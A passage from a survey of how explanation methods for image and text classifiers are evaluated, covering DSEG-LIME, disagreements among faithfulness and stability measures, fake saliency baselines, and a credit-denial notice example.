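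*Beyond Pixels* proposes DSEG-LIME, which takes its segments from SAM. The method discards masks smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree based on how much of one mask lies inside another, so a car can be the parent of its doors and windscreen. LIME scores the large segments first. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits only the highest-scoring segments into their parts and runs LIME again. It assigns each pixel that SAM left out to the nearest segment, so the final groups form a partition.

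The splitting rule saves work but can miss important parts of a segment. If one part raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the whole segment scores about 0, and DSEG-LIME may never split it.

In one example, a classifier assigns a picture of a dog playing a guitar a probability of 0.31 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.24 for "golden retriever". DSEG-LIME highlights regions that people can name more easily than those from quickshift or watershed. According to *Beyond Pixels*, it also did better than other segmentations on several measures with ImageNet classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works, so they used quantitative tests as well as a user study. Unlike AGREED, DSEG-LIME chooses its first segments without using the classifier, so features that interact in the model may not be grouped together.

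### Words, pairs and spans

For text, explanations can use single tokens, pairs of tokens or longer spans. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared the three on two datasets with two models, using three techniques for each kind of explanation and testing four properties. Explanations that show interactions between spans did best on most properties, though each kind had its own strengths.

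The result supports larger units, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the span explanations also show interactions, while the token explanations score each token separately. Comparing pairs with spans is more informative because both show interactions, but the techniques for finding them differ, which may explain part of the difference in results.

### When measures of one property disagree

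Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, found that measures of the same property can also give conflicting results. Choosing a property, such as faithfulness or stability, and measuring it may therefore not settle which method to use. They tested seven real methods and two fake ones on 50 photographs. One fake method produces a map that is bright everywhere except in the top left corner. The other produces a bright spot in the centre, much like the fixed heat map used earlier to test the meanings of consistency.

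The map with the dark corner ranked first on one measure of correctness, average drop, and last of the nine on another, the deletion test. Average drop is how much the model's confidence falls when the image is multiplied by the map. Multiplying by this map removes almost nothing from the image, so the drop was 0.00, the best possible result. Its deletion score was 24.29, where lower is better.

To assess plausibility, the researchers compared the maps with records of where people looked in each photograph. The central spot had a correlation of 0.35 with these records, higher than five of the seven real methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. On a second measure, which captures how much two maps overlap, it scored 0.33, lower than all seven.

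Both fake maps also get a perfect local Lipschitz value, because they never change. Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a stability measure that takes the model into account. It treats the scores as slopes and uses the explanations of two nearby images to predict the model's output halfway between them. If the two predictions differ, the explanations are unstable. Under this measure, the map with the dark corner went from first place to last.

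The new measure can also give a good score to an uninformative map. A map of zeros predicts that the output never changes, so it would score well wherever the model's output is nearly constant. This may have happened in the experiment. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad produce very different maps, but under changes designed to lower the model's output, both had an average of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.69. The results would match if the attribution scores in both sets of maps were too small to affect the predictions.

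Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* that nobody should claim a model has stable explanations after testing only one attribution method. The gap between Grad-CAM and LIME in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's tests supports this.

### Connected, stable and unfaithful

A method that always returns a central square covering 20% of the image passes the same tests as the fixed heat map, and its group is also connected. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the square's IoU with the labelled object will often be fairly high, and the model may classify many of the squares correctly. But the method would return the same square for a model that uses only the corners of the image.

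Contiguity depends only on the mask, and the usual tests of stability and consistency compare one explanation with another, so none of them measures how the model's prediction changes when the group is removed. If an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital's label on the image, an explanation that always highlights the left lung can pass all of these tests and seem plausible to a radiologist. Deleting the lung would expose the problem, because the prediction would stay the same.

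Looking at the heat map can't replace such a test. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that a sound or flawed model can have a faithful or unfaithful explanation, which makes four combinations. A heat map can look convincing in all four cases, but a person who trusts it reaches the right conclusion only if the model is sound and the explanation is faithful.

The review covers 362 publications and sorts the measures into 41 groups. It classifies them by the type of explanation, by how much context the evaluation takes into account, and by which of seven qualities they are meant to test: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency or efficiency. Fidelity corresponds to faithfulness and continuity to the stability of explanations, while plausibility is close to expert alignment. Contiguity has no category of its own. The scheme helps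 researchers avoid testing one quality several times and ignoring another, but it can't resolve disagreements within a category, such as the one between average drop and deletion.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, evaluate groups of features. Sufficiency is how much the model's output falls when only the group is kept (lower is better), and comprehensiveness is how much it falls when the group is removed (higher is better). The third, infidelity, measures how well the attribution scores predict the effect of changes to the input.

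The main case is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a model gives an applicant a risk score of 0.9. Two columns record long payment delays and frequent payment delays. Either one alone adds 0.6 to the score, and both together also add 0.6. A short job history adds another 0.3. If the notice has room for only one reason, the measures give these results.

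| Reason given | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Long delays | 0.3 | 0 |
| Short job history | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both kinds of delay, as one group | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When each column is scored separately, long delays rank highest on sufficiency, but job history ranks highest on comprehensiveness. An applicant who was told about the long delays and corrected only those would still score 0.9. If the two kinds of delay are treated as one reason, that reason ranks above job history on both measures. This works because the model simply adds the effect of the delays to that of job history, which is the condition in the proof by Laberge and Ahmad.

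If the groups still interact, someone has to choose a measure that fits the purpose. Shanklin and colleagues break that decision into three parts: which changes to the input to test, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices must be justified by the explanation's purpose, the rules that govern it and the interests it should protect. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure, which ranks possible notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley-type contribution of the reasons listed. The form of the notice and the purpose of the law support some of the bank's choices. Others are supported only by the mathematical properties of the scores, which don't show that those choices suit a rejected applicant.
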